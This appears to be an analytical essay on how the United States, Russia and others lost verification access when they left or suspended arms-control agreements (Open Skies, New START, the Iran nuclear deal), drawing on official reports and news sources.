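Russia began massing troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, within months of the American exit, which provided an early test of how much the loss of the flights mattered. At the April hearing, General Tod Wolters, the commander of American forces in Europe, said that a "very large" ground force had moved towards Crimea and eastern Ukraine, along with aircraft and ships, but that the movement had levelled off. He could evidently see the buildup without Open Skies flights, but when members of Congress asked for numbers, he would give them only in a closed session.

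An Open Skies flight could have helped with this problem, because anyone could have counted the tanks in its pictures. But allied flights over Russia had stopped, and the American aircraft were about to go into storage.

Commercial satellites filled much of the gap. When Russia built up its forces again from the autumn of 2021, private companies sold pictures of its camps and vehicles, which news organizations published worldwide. Washington also declassified and published some of its own intelligence. By the eve of the invasion, the public could see far more of the Russian army's positions than 42 flights a year would have shown, and the State Department could count the battalion groups near Belgorod.

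Commercial pictures had one advantage as shareable evidence, since they came from companies and not from a government with a case to make. Russian officers had not helped to take them, as they would have on an Open Skies flight, but that probably made little difference. Russia told Ukraine that it was carrying out no significant military activity, and it would probably have said the same if its officers had been involved. The allies most needed to know whether Putin would order an attack, and photographs of tanks could not show that.

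If both countries had stayed in the treaty, Russia might well have stopped the flights anyway. It had kept an aircraft away from its exercise in 2019, and in January 2022 it used the pandemic to cancel Latvia's inspection under the Vienna Document. But it had allowed flights during the crisis of 2014, so a refusal was not certain. A refusal in late 2021 would have given other members one more warning.

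Commercial imagery succeeded in this case partly because the target was so large. More than a hundred thousand troops stayed near the border for months, and news organisations wanted pictures of them. A Baltic government checking one garrison in an ordinary week would have to pay for the pictures itself, and Brookes warned that regular orders of new commercial images might cost too much for many allies. The United States could rely on its own satellites, but, as in the START I gap, the time they spend watching Russia leaves less for other targets.

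### The members without satellites

When the United States left in 2020, the smaller members lost a partner with aircraft, but they kept the right to fly over Russia until Russia left in 2021. Several countries could share one flight, and those without aircraft had often joined American crews, as Estonia and Lithuania did over Kaliningrad. Bacon said that NATO countries without satellites had valued the pictures of Russian bases near their borders and the practice of working with the US Air Force.

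When Russia left, the remaining members also lost the right to fly over it. George Shultz, a former secretary of state, had written in 2012 that for countries without advanced satellites, the flights were the only way to get timely overhead images. By 2021 this was no longer quite true, because they could buy commercial images or ask Washington, which would choose what to show them. Bell and Wier thought that many smaller allies would hate to depend on the United States for images, especially after the Iraq war.

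The remaining 32 members promised to continue with the treaty, but they had much less to observe. Almost a third of all flights had been over Russia and Belarus, including more than half of Canada's. Belarus, which had shared Russia's aircraft because it had none of its own, decided neither to make nor to receive flights in 2022. The obvious destinations left for NATO members were Ukraine, Georgia, and Bosnia and Herzegovina, but those countries' forces did not worry them.

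Aircraft were also scarce. Eight members had certified aircraft at the end of 2021, but Bulgaria had stopped flying, and Canada and France shared a single set of cameras. Sweden, which had leased its aircraft to others, decided to stop in 2022. Germany and Romania hoped to have new aircraft ready late that year.

At the annual conference in October 2021, the members failed to agree on how to divide up the next year's flights. Some had applied to fly over Russia in 2022 even though it was about to leave the treaty, and Russia turned them down. In July, Germany had used its new Open Skies aircraft outside the treaty to photograph flood damage in western Germany.

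## New START: Russia's suspension in 2023 and the treaty's expiry in 2026

By the time Russia suspended New START in February 2023, neither country had inspected the other's nuclear forces for almost three years. The pandemic had stopped inspections in March 2020, and Russia refused to let them resume in 2022. Most of the remaining access ended in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The effects are easier to trace than in the Open Skies case because the Senate had required the State Department to report every year on whether Russia was complying.

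### What New START let each side see

Each country could make 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with non-deployed or converted ones. Twice a year, the two countries exchanged data on the number of deployed warheads, in total and at each missile and submarine base. They also notified each other, by identifier, when a missile or heavy bomber changed base, went into maintenance or left service. *The Military Case for Extending the New START Agreement* (Klotz, 2020) quotes a former State Department official as saying that American inspectors could follow each Russian missile and bomber from production to destruction.

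By 1 February 2023, four weeks before Russia stopped reporting, the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications, or about six a day (*The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty*, American Journal of International Law, 2023).

According to Klotz, both countries used their full quota of inspections every year until early 2020. The combined quota was 36 a year, so nine years account for 324 of the 328 inspections, and the other four took place in the weeks before the pandemic. At 36 a year, the total would have reached 540 by the time the treaty expired. Each side therefore missed about 106 inspections, roughly half of them before Russia suspended the treaty.

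New START also barred each side from interfering with the other's national technical means, such as satellites, or using concealment to stop them from checking compliance. When a country destroyed a missile, it had to leave the remains in the open for 60 days so that the other side's satellites could see them. The INF Treaty's similar ban on interference had ended in 2019.

### How the access ended

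The United States and Russia agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 but kept exchanging data and notifications. In February 2021, Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended the treaty by five years, the most it allowed, although there had been no inspections for 11 months. From mid-2021, the two governments discussed resuming inspections but could not agree on how, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*.

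The United States ended its side of the pause in inspections in June 2022 and announced an inspection in August. Russia responded by exempting all its sites from inspection under a clause that allowed temporary exemptions, arguing that American visa and travel restrictions were keeping its own inspectors out. The United States replied that the clause covered particular problems at particular sites, and that it was ready to receive Russian teams. In November Russia called off a meeting of the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's forum for complaints, four days before it was due to start.

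Putin announced the suspension on 21 February 2023, and a week later Russia stopped sending data and notifications. The Russian Foreign Ministry said that the United States was seeking Russia's "strategic defeat", and that this amounted to a fundamental change of circumstances since the treaty was signed. Russia promised to keep to the treaty's weapons limits and continue announcing missile launches. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) reports that Putin would resume Russia's other treaty obligations only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and France and Britain joined arms control talks.

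The United States responded in two steps, described in the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). On 30 March, after confirming that Russia would not send its data, the United States withheld its own. On 1 June it stopped sending notifications, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and said it would not share telemetry. It kept announcing missile launches and major exercises because separate agreements from 1988 and 1989 required it to.

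| Step | What the United States lost | What Russia lost |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed pause, March 2020 | Inspections | Inspections |
| Russian refusal, August 2022 | The chance to resume inspections | Little, since it had not asked for an inspection since February 2020 |
| Russian suspension, February 2023 | Data exchanges and notifications | Nothing at first |
| American countermeasures, March and June 2023 | Nothing more | Data exchanges, then notifications |
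| Expiry, February 2026 | The ban on interfering with its satellites | The ban on interfering with its satellites |

### Did Russia pay for its own suspension?

Russia lost some information when it suspended New START, because Washington retaliated quickly. NATO members had kept sending Russia data for almost four years after it suspended the CFE Treaty. Under New START, Russia received no American data at the next exchange, and American notifications continued for only about three months after Russia stopped sending its own.

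Russia probably lost less than the United States did. In May 2023 Washington published its totals of 1,419 warheads and 662 deployed missiles and bombers, a small part of the data it had withheld. Russia could also learn a good deal about American forces from public sources, while American analysts had no comparable source on Russia. When the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas, Russia lost a right it had not tried to use for more than three years.

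Russia gave up inspections that it had seemed to want. It had long complained about how the United States modified some American bombers and submarine launch tubes to prevent their nuclear use, because it suspected that the changes were reversible. New START allowed Russian inspectors to examine the modified equipment. By refusing inspections and then suspending the treaty, Russia lost its best means of checking whether its suspicion was correct.

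The American countermeasures did not restore access. Washington had said it would reverse them if Russia returned to compliance, but an American official said in June 2023 that Moscow had "refused to change their current course", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*. Russia evidently preferred to lose the American data rather than reopen its own forces to scrutiny.

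### What the State Department could no longer confirm

As of February 2020, the State Department had certified every year that Russia was complying with New START, but its report on 2022 did not do so. In a passage quoted by The Washington Times (2023), the department said it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads throughout the year. It explained that Russia was very close to the limit and that American inspectors could not spot-check its declarations. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the department still thought that Russia was probably below the limit at the end of 2022 and that any earlier excess had not been militarily significant.

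Russia's last declaration, for 1 September 2022, listed 1,549 warheads, one below the treaty's limit of 1,550. Two extra warheads on a single missile would have put it over. The State Department refused to confirm Russia's compliance both because it had lost access and because the margin was so small. Had Russia declared 1,400 warheads, the department could probably have tolerated much more uncertainty before refusing to do so.

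Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance* reports that, as of July 2023, the department had seen no significant Russian activity above the treaty's limits. The department warned, however, that its confidence "will diminish over time" if Russia kept refusing to carry out the verification measures.

The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) covers 2024, the second year of the suspension. The department judged that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. It called this a serious compliance concern. But it had "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the limits, and it did not consider the violations a threat to American national security.

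The State Department says publicly only that Russia "may have" slightly exceeded the limit, and it does not identify any missile or base involved. Further details are in a secret annex. When the United States raised its concerns, Russia repeated in December 2024 that it would respect the limits but declined to provide any information that might have settled the matter.

The department also acknowledged that inspections, data and notifications would not have removed all doubt about the exact number. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee had conceded much the same in 2010, when it recommended the treaty. Still, the department called the missing information "uniquely valuable" for judging compliance.

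### Why satellites can rule out a large breach but not a small one

The two judgements about 2024 are compatible because satellites are much better at one of these tasks than the other. They are better at detecting the addition of hundreds of warheads to a missile force, since convoys have to carry the warheads from storage and crews have to open many missiles, at several bases, over weeks or months. Each step gives satellites another chance to detect the work.

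Suppose satellites have a 5 percent chance of detecting the work when Russia adds warheads to any one missile. The chance of detecting at least one case is about 10 percent if Russia adds warheads to two missiles, and over 99 percent if it adds them to 100. The real odds are secret, and one suspicious convoy would not prove much by itself, but a large buildup would still be easier to detect than a small one.

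Counting the warheads on a particular missile is much harder. Once the nose cover is on, a missile with four warheads looks like one with three. Crews can load mobile and submarine missiles under a roof. A convoy may also carry decoys, which missiles release to confuse missile defences. If analysts could estimate the Russian total to within 5 percent, their estimate for a true figure of 1,549 could fall anywhere from about 1,470 to 1,630. They could be sure that Russia did not have 2,000 deployed warheads, but not that it had no more than 1,550.

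The warhead total also changes during routine operations. If a submarine with 16 missiles, each carrying four warheads, goes into long-term maintenance and the crew removes the missiles, 64 warheads drop out of the count. Russia used to report such changes. Without these notifications, American analysts may see that the submarine is in dock but still have to work out whether its missiles are on board and how many warheads they held. When the total is near the limit, an error about one submarine is enough to put the estimate on the wrong side of it.

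### What a 2019 study expected

*Nuclear Arms Control Without a Treaty?*, Vince Manzo's March 2019 study for the American research organisation CNA, examined what would happen if New START expired without a successor. The treaty was still working normally at the time.

Manzo illustrated what the United States loses without the treaty with an example from 2015, when Putin said that Russia would field 40 more intercontinental missiles that year. Under the treaty, Russia had to announce each new missile before it left the factory, name the base it was going to, and report when older missiles left service. American inspectors could later check the warheads on some of the new ones. Without the treaty, the United States would have to watch factories, bases and storage sites almost constantly to learn the same things about the missiles, and could still only roughly estimate their warheads.

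He also thought the United States would struggle to interpret its satellite images. It had fewer experts on Russia than during the Cold War, and those who studied Russian nuclear forces had spent decades working with treaty data.

In his view, Russia would lose something too, though less. The United States had cut its land-based missiles to one warhead each, for a total of 400, and Russian inspectors could confirm this. Without inspections, Russian planners might assume that the same missiles carried 800. Russia would also lose the right to examine new American weapons. The next American missile submarine, due in the early 2030s, is supposed to have 16 launch tubes, and Russia will now have no treaty right to count them.

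Manzo's main forecast was that each country would know the other's warhead numbers less precisely. For the United States, this came true more than three years before the treaty expired, when the State Department could not confirm the Russian total for 2022. Manzo also expected American intelligence to still detect a large build-up, which fits the department's high confidence about 2024, although Russia may never have attempted one. He correctly expected notices of missile launches and major exercises to continue under the older agreements.

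His warning about worst-case planning has less support so far. Military planners may have made pessimistic assumptions in secret, but in January 2025 the State Department said publicly that there was no dangerous strategic imbalance. When Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, suggested in February 2026 that the United States could deploy more warheads, he cited China's build-up and Russian weapons that New START had not covered. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, does not report him mentioning missing data.

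Manzo also estimated that, without limits, by the late 2020s the United States could have about 620 more warheads ready in a crisis than it would under the limits, and Russia about 510 more. These figures include the weapons he assumed each bomber would carry. Neither side could change the balance much if the other responded, but each would have reason to build up in case the other did. His scenario did not include the arrangement that followed the suspension, in which for three years both governments said they were keeping to the limits but neither let the other check.

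### What was left to lose in 2026

Supporters of New START have often described its expiry as a loss of insight into Russian forces. NTI's fact sheet *The End of New START* warns that losing the exchange of information leaves room for misunderstanding and worst-case planning. In 2019, when the US still had this access, John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, said that nothing could replace the "eyes-on/hands-on ability to look at something", according to Klotz.

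By the end, sceptics saw little in New START worth saving. In a January 2026 letter published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026), two House Republicans told the secretary of state that Russia had repeatedly violated the treaty and exploited its terms while the treaty constrained the United States. Dodge (2025) called New START a failed agreement in *Next Steps in Arms Control* and argued that confident official statements about Russian behaviour delayed a stronger response.

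The sceptics are mostly right about access, because inspections had stopped in 2020 and data exchanges and notifications in 2023, before the treaty expired. A longer treaty might have given Russia time to end its suspension, but Putin's conditions made that unlikely. Neither country chose to leave in 2026, since the treaty had run its full term and they had already used the one extension it allowed.

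The most important exception is the ban on interfering with satellites. In its findings on 2024, the State Department accuses Russia of refusing inspections, meetings, notifications, data and talks on telemetry, but not of interfering with satellites. So the ban, or at least Russia's restraint, seems to have survived the suspension. It matters more now than when inspectors were visiting, because the United States relies heavily on satellites for its confidence that there has been no large build-up.

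Manzo was unsure whether Russia would start to interfere with American monitoring after the treaty ended. Some Russian experts had argued for a more secretive nuclear force, and Russia could do this by jamming satellites or, less provocatively, by hiding more of its activity. He thought such efforts might work poorly at first and better later, as American knowledge of Russian forces went out of date. The separate agreements on launches and exercises would not prevent this.

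Congress also lost the yearly compliance reports when the treaty ended. NTI points out that the public versions had given outsiders a regular view of what the US government knew about Russian forces. Without them, the public may not find out if American confidence in that knowledge falls further.

Much of the argument in 2026 was about the treaty's limits themselves. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to them for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. Six days after the treaty expired, Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would stay within the limits only as long as the United States did. Later that month, a State Department official said he knew of no informal understanding to observe the limits, according to Antiwar.com's *State Department Official*.

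Rose Gottemoeller told a Senate committee that if the United States began adding warheads, Russia could add its own faster. Lavrov's condition makes it important for each side to know what the other is doing. Russia would probably learn of a large American increase from public debate and budgets, while the United States would have to rely mainly on satellites, which could miss a modest Russian increase. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether Russia has kept its promise, because it last declared its numbers in 2022.

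### Inspection by satellite

Governments could in principle restore some access without a new treaty. Klotz doubted that ordinary inspections could continue without one, because both countries would first have to settle issues such as foreign teams' access to classified sites. One of Manzo's proposals avoids this problem by using a satellite instead of inspectors.

Several times a year, each country would pick one of the other's missile or submarine bases. If Arden picked Belmark's base at Tarn, for example, Belmark would send Arden a list of the missiles there and the number of warheads on each. Arden would choose one missile, Belmark's crew would prepare it as they would for a visiting inspection team, and Arden would photograph the covered warheads from space.

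This would let Arden count warheads without sending anyone to Tarn. Belmark would not have to worry about what inspectors might learn on the way in, or argue about visas. But a satellite cannot keep the missile in sight while the crew prepares it, so Belmark might have time to remove an extra warhead. The satellite also cannot read a serial number or hold a radiation detector to a suspicious object, and clouds could block its view. The photographs would be better evidence than ordinary satellite images, but worse than a visit.

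As supporting measures, Manzo suggested that the two countries keep exchanging data twice a year and announce changes in advance so that they could be observed by satellite. They would also leave destroyed weapons in view, brief each other on new ones and promise not to use sophisticated methods to defeat each other's monitoring. He called such measures "imperfect substitutes at best" for the treaty.

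Satellite inspections would need Russia's cooperation, which New START had lacked since 2022. They would have addressed Russia's complaint that its inspectors could not travel, but Russia also stopped sending data and notifications, which required no travel. Its refusal in 2023 was a political choice that better technology would not have changed.

In late September 2026 the Kremlin said that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" and would take a long time, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement set out no steps towards limiting weapons. The United States and Russia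 have now gone more than six and a half years without inspecting each other's missile bases, compared with about 16 months after START I lapsed.

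## The Iran nuclear deal: access held by international inspectors

Inspections in Iran continued after the United States left the nuclear deal on 8 May 2018, unlike American flights over Russia, which ended when the United States left the Open Skies Treaty. The inspectors in Iran worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, so their access did not depend on American membership. They lost access in stages, in 2021, 2022 and 2025, and each stage had causes besides the American exit.

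In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for the lifting of sanctions. The deal was a political commitment, not a treaty, and had no exit clause or notice period, so Donald Trump could withdraw the United States just by announcing it.

### What the deal added to ordinary safeguards

Iran has had a safeguards agreement with the IAEA since 1974, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. It must declare its nuclear sites and material, and inspectors check that none of the material has gone missing. Under the deal, Iran also applied the Additional Protocol and Modified Code 3.1, both described in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The Additional Protocol gives inspectors more information and lets them visit more places, including some that Iran has not declared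 as nuclear sites. Modified Code 3.1 requires Iran to report a new plant as soon as it decides to build one, whereas the older rule normally required a report only 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

The deal itself went further, letting inspectors visit the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow every day if they asked. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from under 1 percent in natural uranium to a few percent for a power station or about 90 percent for a bomb. Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders linked in groups called cascades. A monitor on the pipes at Natanz let inspectors track enrichment remotely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022). Inspectors also had electronic seals, and cameras on stored centrifuges and on the workshops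 that made rotor tubes and bellows, two key centrifuge parts.

The workshop cameras filled a large gap, because ordinary safeguards track nuclear material and a newly built centrifuge contains none. The deal provided for daily visits by inspectors for 15 years and monitoring of centrifuge rotors and bellows for 20. Most of this access still had more than a decade to run when the United States left.

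### The 33 months after the exit

The IAEA kept all of this access until 23 February 2021, according to its *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022). Iran stayed within the deal's limits for a year after the American exit, then began to break them step by step. Inspectors were still there, so they could date each breach. By 1 July 2019 Iran had more enriched uranium than the deal allowed, and a week later it was enriching beyond the limit of 3.67 percent. In January 2021 it reached 20 percent.

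After leaving the deal, the United States could still read the inspectors' findings, because the IAEA reports every quarter to its 35-nation board, which includes the United States. But it gave up its seat on the Joint Commission, the committee where the deal's members settled disputes, including those over access to suspicious sites.

In December 2020, days after the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh was killed, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to restrict inspections unless other countries lifted their sanctions. Iran blamed Israel for the killing. The first large cut in access followed in February 2021, when Iran stopped applying modified Code 3.1 and the Additional Protocol, and ended daily visits and the monitoring of centrifuge production. Inspectors still regularly visited the enrichment plants under the 1974 agreement.

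The cameras kept running, but Iran held the recordings and the IAEA could not see them. The agency hoped to use the recordings to fill the gap in its records if the deal was revived. In June 2022, after the IAEA's board censured Iran over its safeguards obligations, Iran demanded that the agency remove the equipment, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2022), a research group in Washington. Inspectors took down 27 cameras, the enrichment monitor at Natanz and a device that measured the output of a heavy-water plant.

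| What inspectors could check | Until February 2021 | February 2021 to June 2022 | June 2022 to June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge production | Yes | Cameras ran, but Iran kept the recordings | No | No |
| Enrichment plants | Daily visits on request | Regular visits | Regular visits | No |
| Uranium enriched to 60 percent | Iran had none | Yes | Yes | No |
| Undeclared sites, under the Additional Protocol | Yes | No | No | No |

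### Why inspectors cannot rebuild the centrifuge count

The gap in monitoring leaves the same doubt about Iran's rotors as a gap in inspections would leave about Belmark's missiles at Tarn. Inspectors could count the rotors Iran showed them, but not any it had made since February 2021 and put somewhere else.

Complete recordings from the workshop cameras could have removed that doubt, but some were soon missing. In 2021 an unexplained attack hit a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, and the IAEA later found that cameras from the site were damaged or destroyed. Karimi and Debre, in *Iran's nuclear chief admits removal of damaged IAEA cameras*, report that the head of Iran's nuclear programme said the cameras were removed because other powers had failed to keep the deal. By June 2022 the IAEA had acknowledged that it could never fully reconstruct rotor and bellows production since February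 2021 because of the lost data.

That September, the IAEA still thought it might reconstruct a partial record if it had Iran's own records, extra inspections and intact recordings. Even then, it expected "considerable challenges" in confirming the number of centrifuges. By May 2025, after more than four years without this monitoring, the IAEA had concluded that it had permanently lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate (*Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025).

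Just before the strikes of June 2025, Iran's three known enrichment plants held more than 20,000 centrifuges. At Fordow, about 350 advanced centrifuges were producing more than 34 kilograms of 60 percent enriched uranium a month from uranium already enriched to 20 percent. An error of less than 2 percent in the centrifuge count could therefore leave enough machines uncounted for a similar operation, provided that Iran also had uranium to feed them.

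### The missing 60 percent uranium

Inspectors kept track of Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium much longer. Iran first made it in April 2021, after the cut in access, but at declared plants where inspectors could still measure it. The IAEA's figures for the stockpile rose from 55.6 kilograms in August 2022 to 408.6 in May 2025 and 440.9 on 13 June 2025, of which inspectors had verified 432.9. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as a rough measure of the amount needed for one bomb. At 60 percent enrichment, 440.9 kilograms of uranium contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs by that measure if Iran enriched it further.

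Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and decided by the end of the month to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran may also have moved some of its nuclear material, since its foreign minister had written on the first day of the attacks that it would take "special measures" to protect the material. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (September 2025) reports that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's uranium.

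Inspectors regained access to some sites. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on steps for resuming inspections. Iran declared that agreement over in November, after the IAEA's board passed a critical resolution. Iran's foreign minister said the resolution had disrupted cooperation, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. By 27 February 2026 inspectors had visited 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). The thirteenth was an unfinished power station with no nuclear material. Iran had not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites.

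The United States and Israel attacked again the next day, and inspections stopped once more. Since then inspectors have returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power station. The IAEA aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, but by late November 2026 it had not checked Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent for more than 17 months.

Satellite pictures have been a weak substitute for inspections. Early in 2026 they showed the IAEA regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent, but not what the vehicles were carrying. In June the agency reported that it could not provide any information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium, or say whether Iran had stopped enriching.

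Inspectors have also never seen Iran's fourth declared enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran told the agency about it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). If Iran had still been applying modified Code 3.1, it would have had to report the plant when it decided to build it, and inspectors might have seen it before the war.

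The uranium record may be easier to repair than the centrifuge record, because inspectors know Iran had about 440 kilograms in June 2025. If Iran let them measure that amount again, most of the doubt would disappear. But if they found only 400, the missing 40 or so, roughly enough for one bomb, could be under rubble or in a hidden store.

### What spies found and what inspectors found

In February 2018, three months before the United States withdrew, Daniel Coats, then director of national intelligence, told the Senate that the deal had made Iran's nuclear activities more transparent, mainly by improving the IAEA's access. US intelligence agencies continued to make firm judgements after inspectors lost much of that access. In March 2025, four years after Iran first cut it, Coats's successor Tulsi Gabbard told the Senate that the agencies still believed Iran was not building a nuclear weapon.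 That judgement concerned a decision by Iran's leaders, which cameras in a rotor workshop could not have recorded. The loss of access did more to weaken estimates of how many centrifuges Iran could build and how quickly it could make a bomb if it chose to.

Sceptics of inspections can point out that inspectors did not uncover Iran's most important secrets. An Iranian exile group revealed the Natanz plant in 2002. The United States, Britain and France exposed Fordow in 2009 after their intelligence services watched it being built. In 2018 Israeli agents took an archive of Iran's past weapons work from a Tehran warehouse. IAEA inspectors mostly visit sites they already know about, so a satellite, an intercepted message or a defector is more likely to reveal a secret plant.

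Inspectors can turn a tip into evidence that other governments accept. In September 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly identified a suspected nuclear warehouse at Turquzabad, in Tehran. Inspectors took samples there in 2019 and found particles of processed uranium. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2022/42)* (2022) lists Turquzabad as one of three undeclared locations with such particles. A government that distrusted Israeli intelligence had more reason to believe the IAEA's laboratory results. The United States had already left the deal when inspectors visited, but Iran was still applying the Additional Protocol, which gave them the right to follow up such tips. They have not had that right since Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021.

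In late 2026 the United States was offering up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026). The offer suggests that US intelligence still has gaps. Iran complained to the IAEA and stressed that the agency must keep its findings confidential. This concern fits Coe and Vaynman's argument that inspections can help an attacker. If Iran told inspectors where its uranium enriched to 60 percent was, the information might reach governments that had already bombed its nuclear sites twice.

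### How much of the loss to charge to the American exit

The US withdrawal was the main cause of Iran's cut to inspectors' access in February 2021. The deal's text included Iran's warning that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments. The United States reimposed sanctions, and Iranian lawmakers demanded their removal in the law that led to the cut. But Iran chose to retaliate by restricting inspectors, and it did so almost three years after the withdrawal. The IAEA also considers modified Code 3.1 a legal obligation that Iran cannot suspend on its own, whatever happens to the deal.

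The US exit from the deal contributed less directly to the loss of monitoring cameras in 2022. Iran ordered their removal in response to a censure by the International Atomic Energy Agency's board, but if the deal had still been working, Iran would have risked losing sanctions relief by doing so.

Iran and Western governments disagree about who is to blame for inspectors' loss of access since June 2025. In *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors* (2025), Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, blamed the American and Israeli attacks. A year later he said that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), by the Iranian state media outlet Press TV. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle kept inspectors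 out, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (2026).

The attacks ended the inspections, and Iran had good reason to expect more attacks. But it let inspectors into 12 undamaged sites while keeping them out of the bombed ones, and it did not give them the report on the uranium that its 1974 agreement requires. In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that it would not discuss resuming inspections while under threat of attack.

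The US exit may have done more harm by ending Iran's restraint than by directly ending inspectors' access. Until 2031, the deal would have limited Iran to about 203 kilograms of enriched uranium, none of it above 3.67 percent. When the bombing began, Iran had about 9,875 kilograms, almost 49 times the limit. Iran might have broken the limits even if the United States had stayed, but it kept to them for a year after the exit. If it had continued to do so, inspectors would have had no 60 percent uranium to lose track of in 2025.

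## Who paid for the lost access

The departing state did not clearly lose the most access under any of the six agreements. Some of the access had already expired, and much of the rest mattered more to a rival, an ally or an international agency than to the departing state. The Open Skies Treaty has two rows because the United States and Russia left it separately.

| Agreement (leaver, year) | What ended the access | What the leaver lost | What replaced it | Who else lost | What the leaver gained by closing itself off |
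|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF (United States, 2019) | Inspection rights expired in 2001 | Data updates with almost nothing in them | Satellites and other intelligence, already in use | Russia, the same few rights | Nothing, since Russian inspectors had left long before |
| START I (no leaver, 2009) | The term ran out | Both sides lost inspections, data, notifications and telemetry | Satellites, then New START | Perhaps American troops abroad, who needed the same satellites | Russia could test new missiles without sharing telemetry |
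| CFE (Russia, 2007) | Russian suspension | Inspections at once, NATO's data four years later | Vienna Document visits, public sources, perhaps allies' data | NATO members and Russia's other neighbours | Fewer foreign inspectors, and no more reports on its flanks |
| Open Skies (United States, 2020) | American withdrawal | Flights over Russia | Its own satellites and commercial images | Russia, and allies that shared American flights | No Russian flights over its territory |
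| Open Skies (Russia, 2021) | Russian withdrawal | Flights over Europe, including American bases | Its own satellites and commercial images | European members and Canada | No flights over its troops as they gathered near Ukraine |
| New START (Russia, 2023) | A pandemic pause, then Russian refusal and suspension | American data and notifications, within about three months | Public information on American forces | The United States | Secrecy about the warheads on each missile |
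| Iran deal (United States, 2018) | Iranian cuts from 2021, then the attacks of 2025 | Its seat on the disputes committee, and later much of what the IAEA could report | Satellites and spies | Every government that relied on the IAEA | Nothing, since the deal opened no American sites |

The United States left three of these agreements, none of which was giving American inspectors access to Russian or Iranian bases at the time. Russia, which was warier of inspections than the United States, suspended the two agreements that entitled foreign inspectors to visit its bases. This pattern probably arose because a state that highly values its access has a reason to stay. The states that left therefore probably lost less than a typical member would.

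### What decides the price

A state that leaves a treaty loses less if it can observe from above what the treaty let it see. Vaddi (2019), in *The Importance of the New START Treaty*, told a House committee that this was largely possible for missile silos and the movements of large weapons, but not for the number of warheads on a missile. Shortly before he spoke, Russia had shown American inspectors the Avangard, as New START required. The Avangard is a new weapon that is launched on a missile and then glides to its target at very high speed.

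New START did not cover Russia's short-range nuclear weapons, so they give some idea of what the United States knows about hidden weapons without such rights. In a talk published by the Hudson Institute, Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, put the number of warheads at "up to 2,000". He said that Russia's lack of transparency left his analysts unsure how large the stockpile was and where it was kept. By contrast, Russia's last declaration gave a figure of 1,549 for long-range weapons. The comparison is a little unfair, because warheads in storage are harder to count than warheads on missiles, but it shows how imprecise an estimate can be when nobody has the right to check.

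How much a state loses by leaving a treaty depends as much on its rival's openness as on its own satellites. Russia could close its bases to inspectors and still follow its rival fairly well from public sources. A Baltic government has neither good satellites nor an open rival, so it stood to lose a lot when Russia closed itself off.

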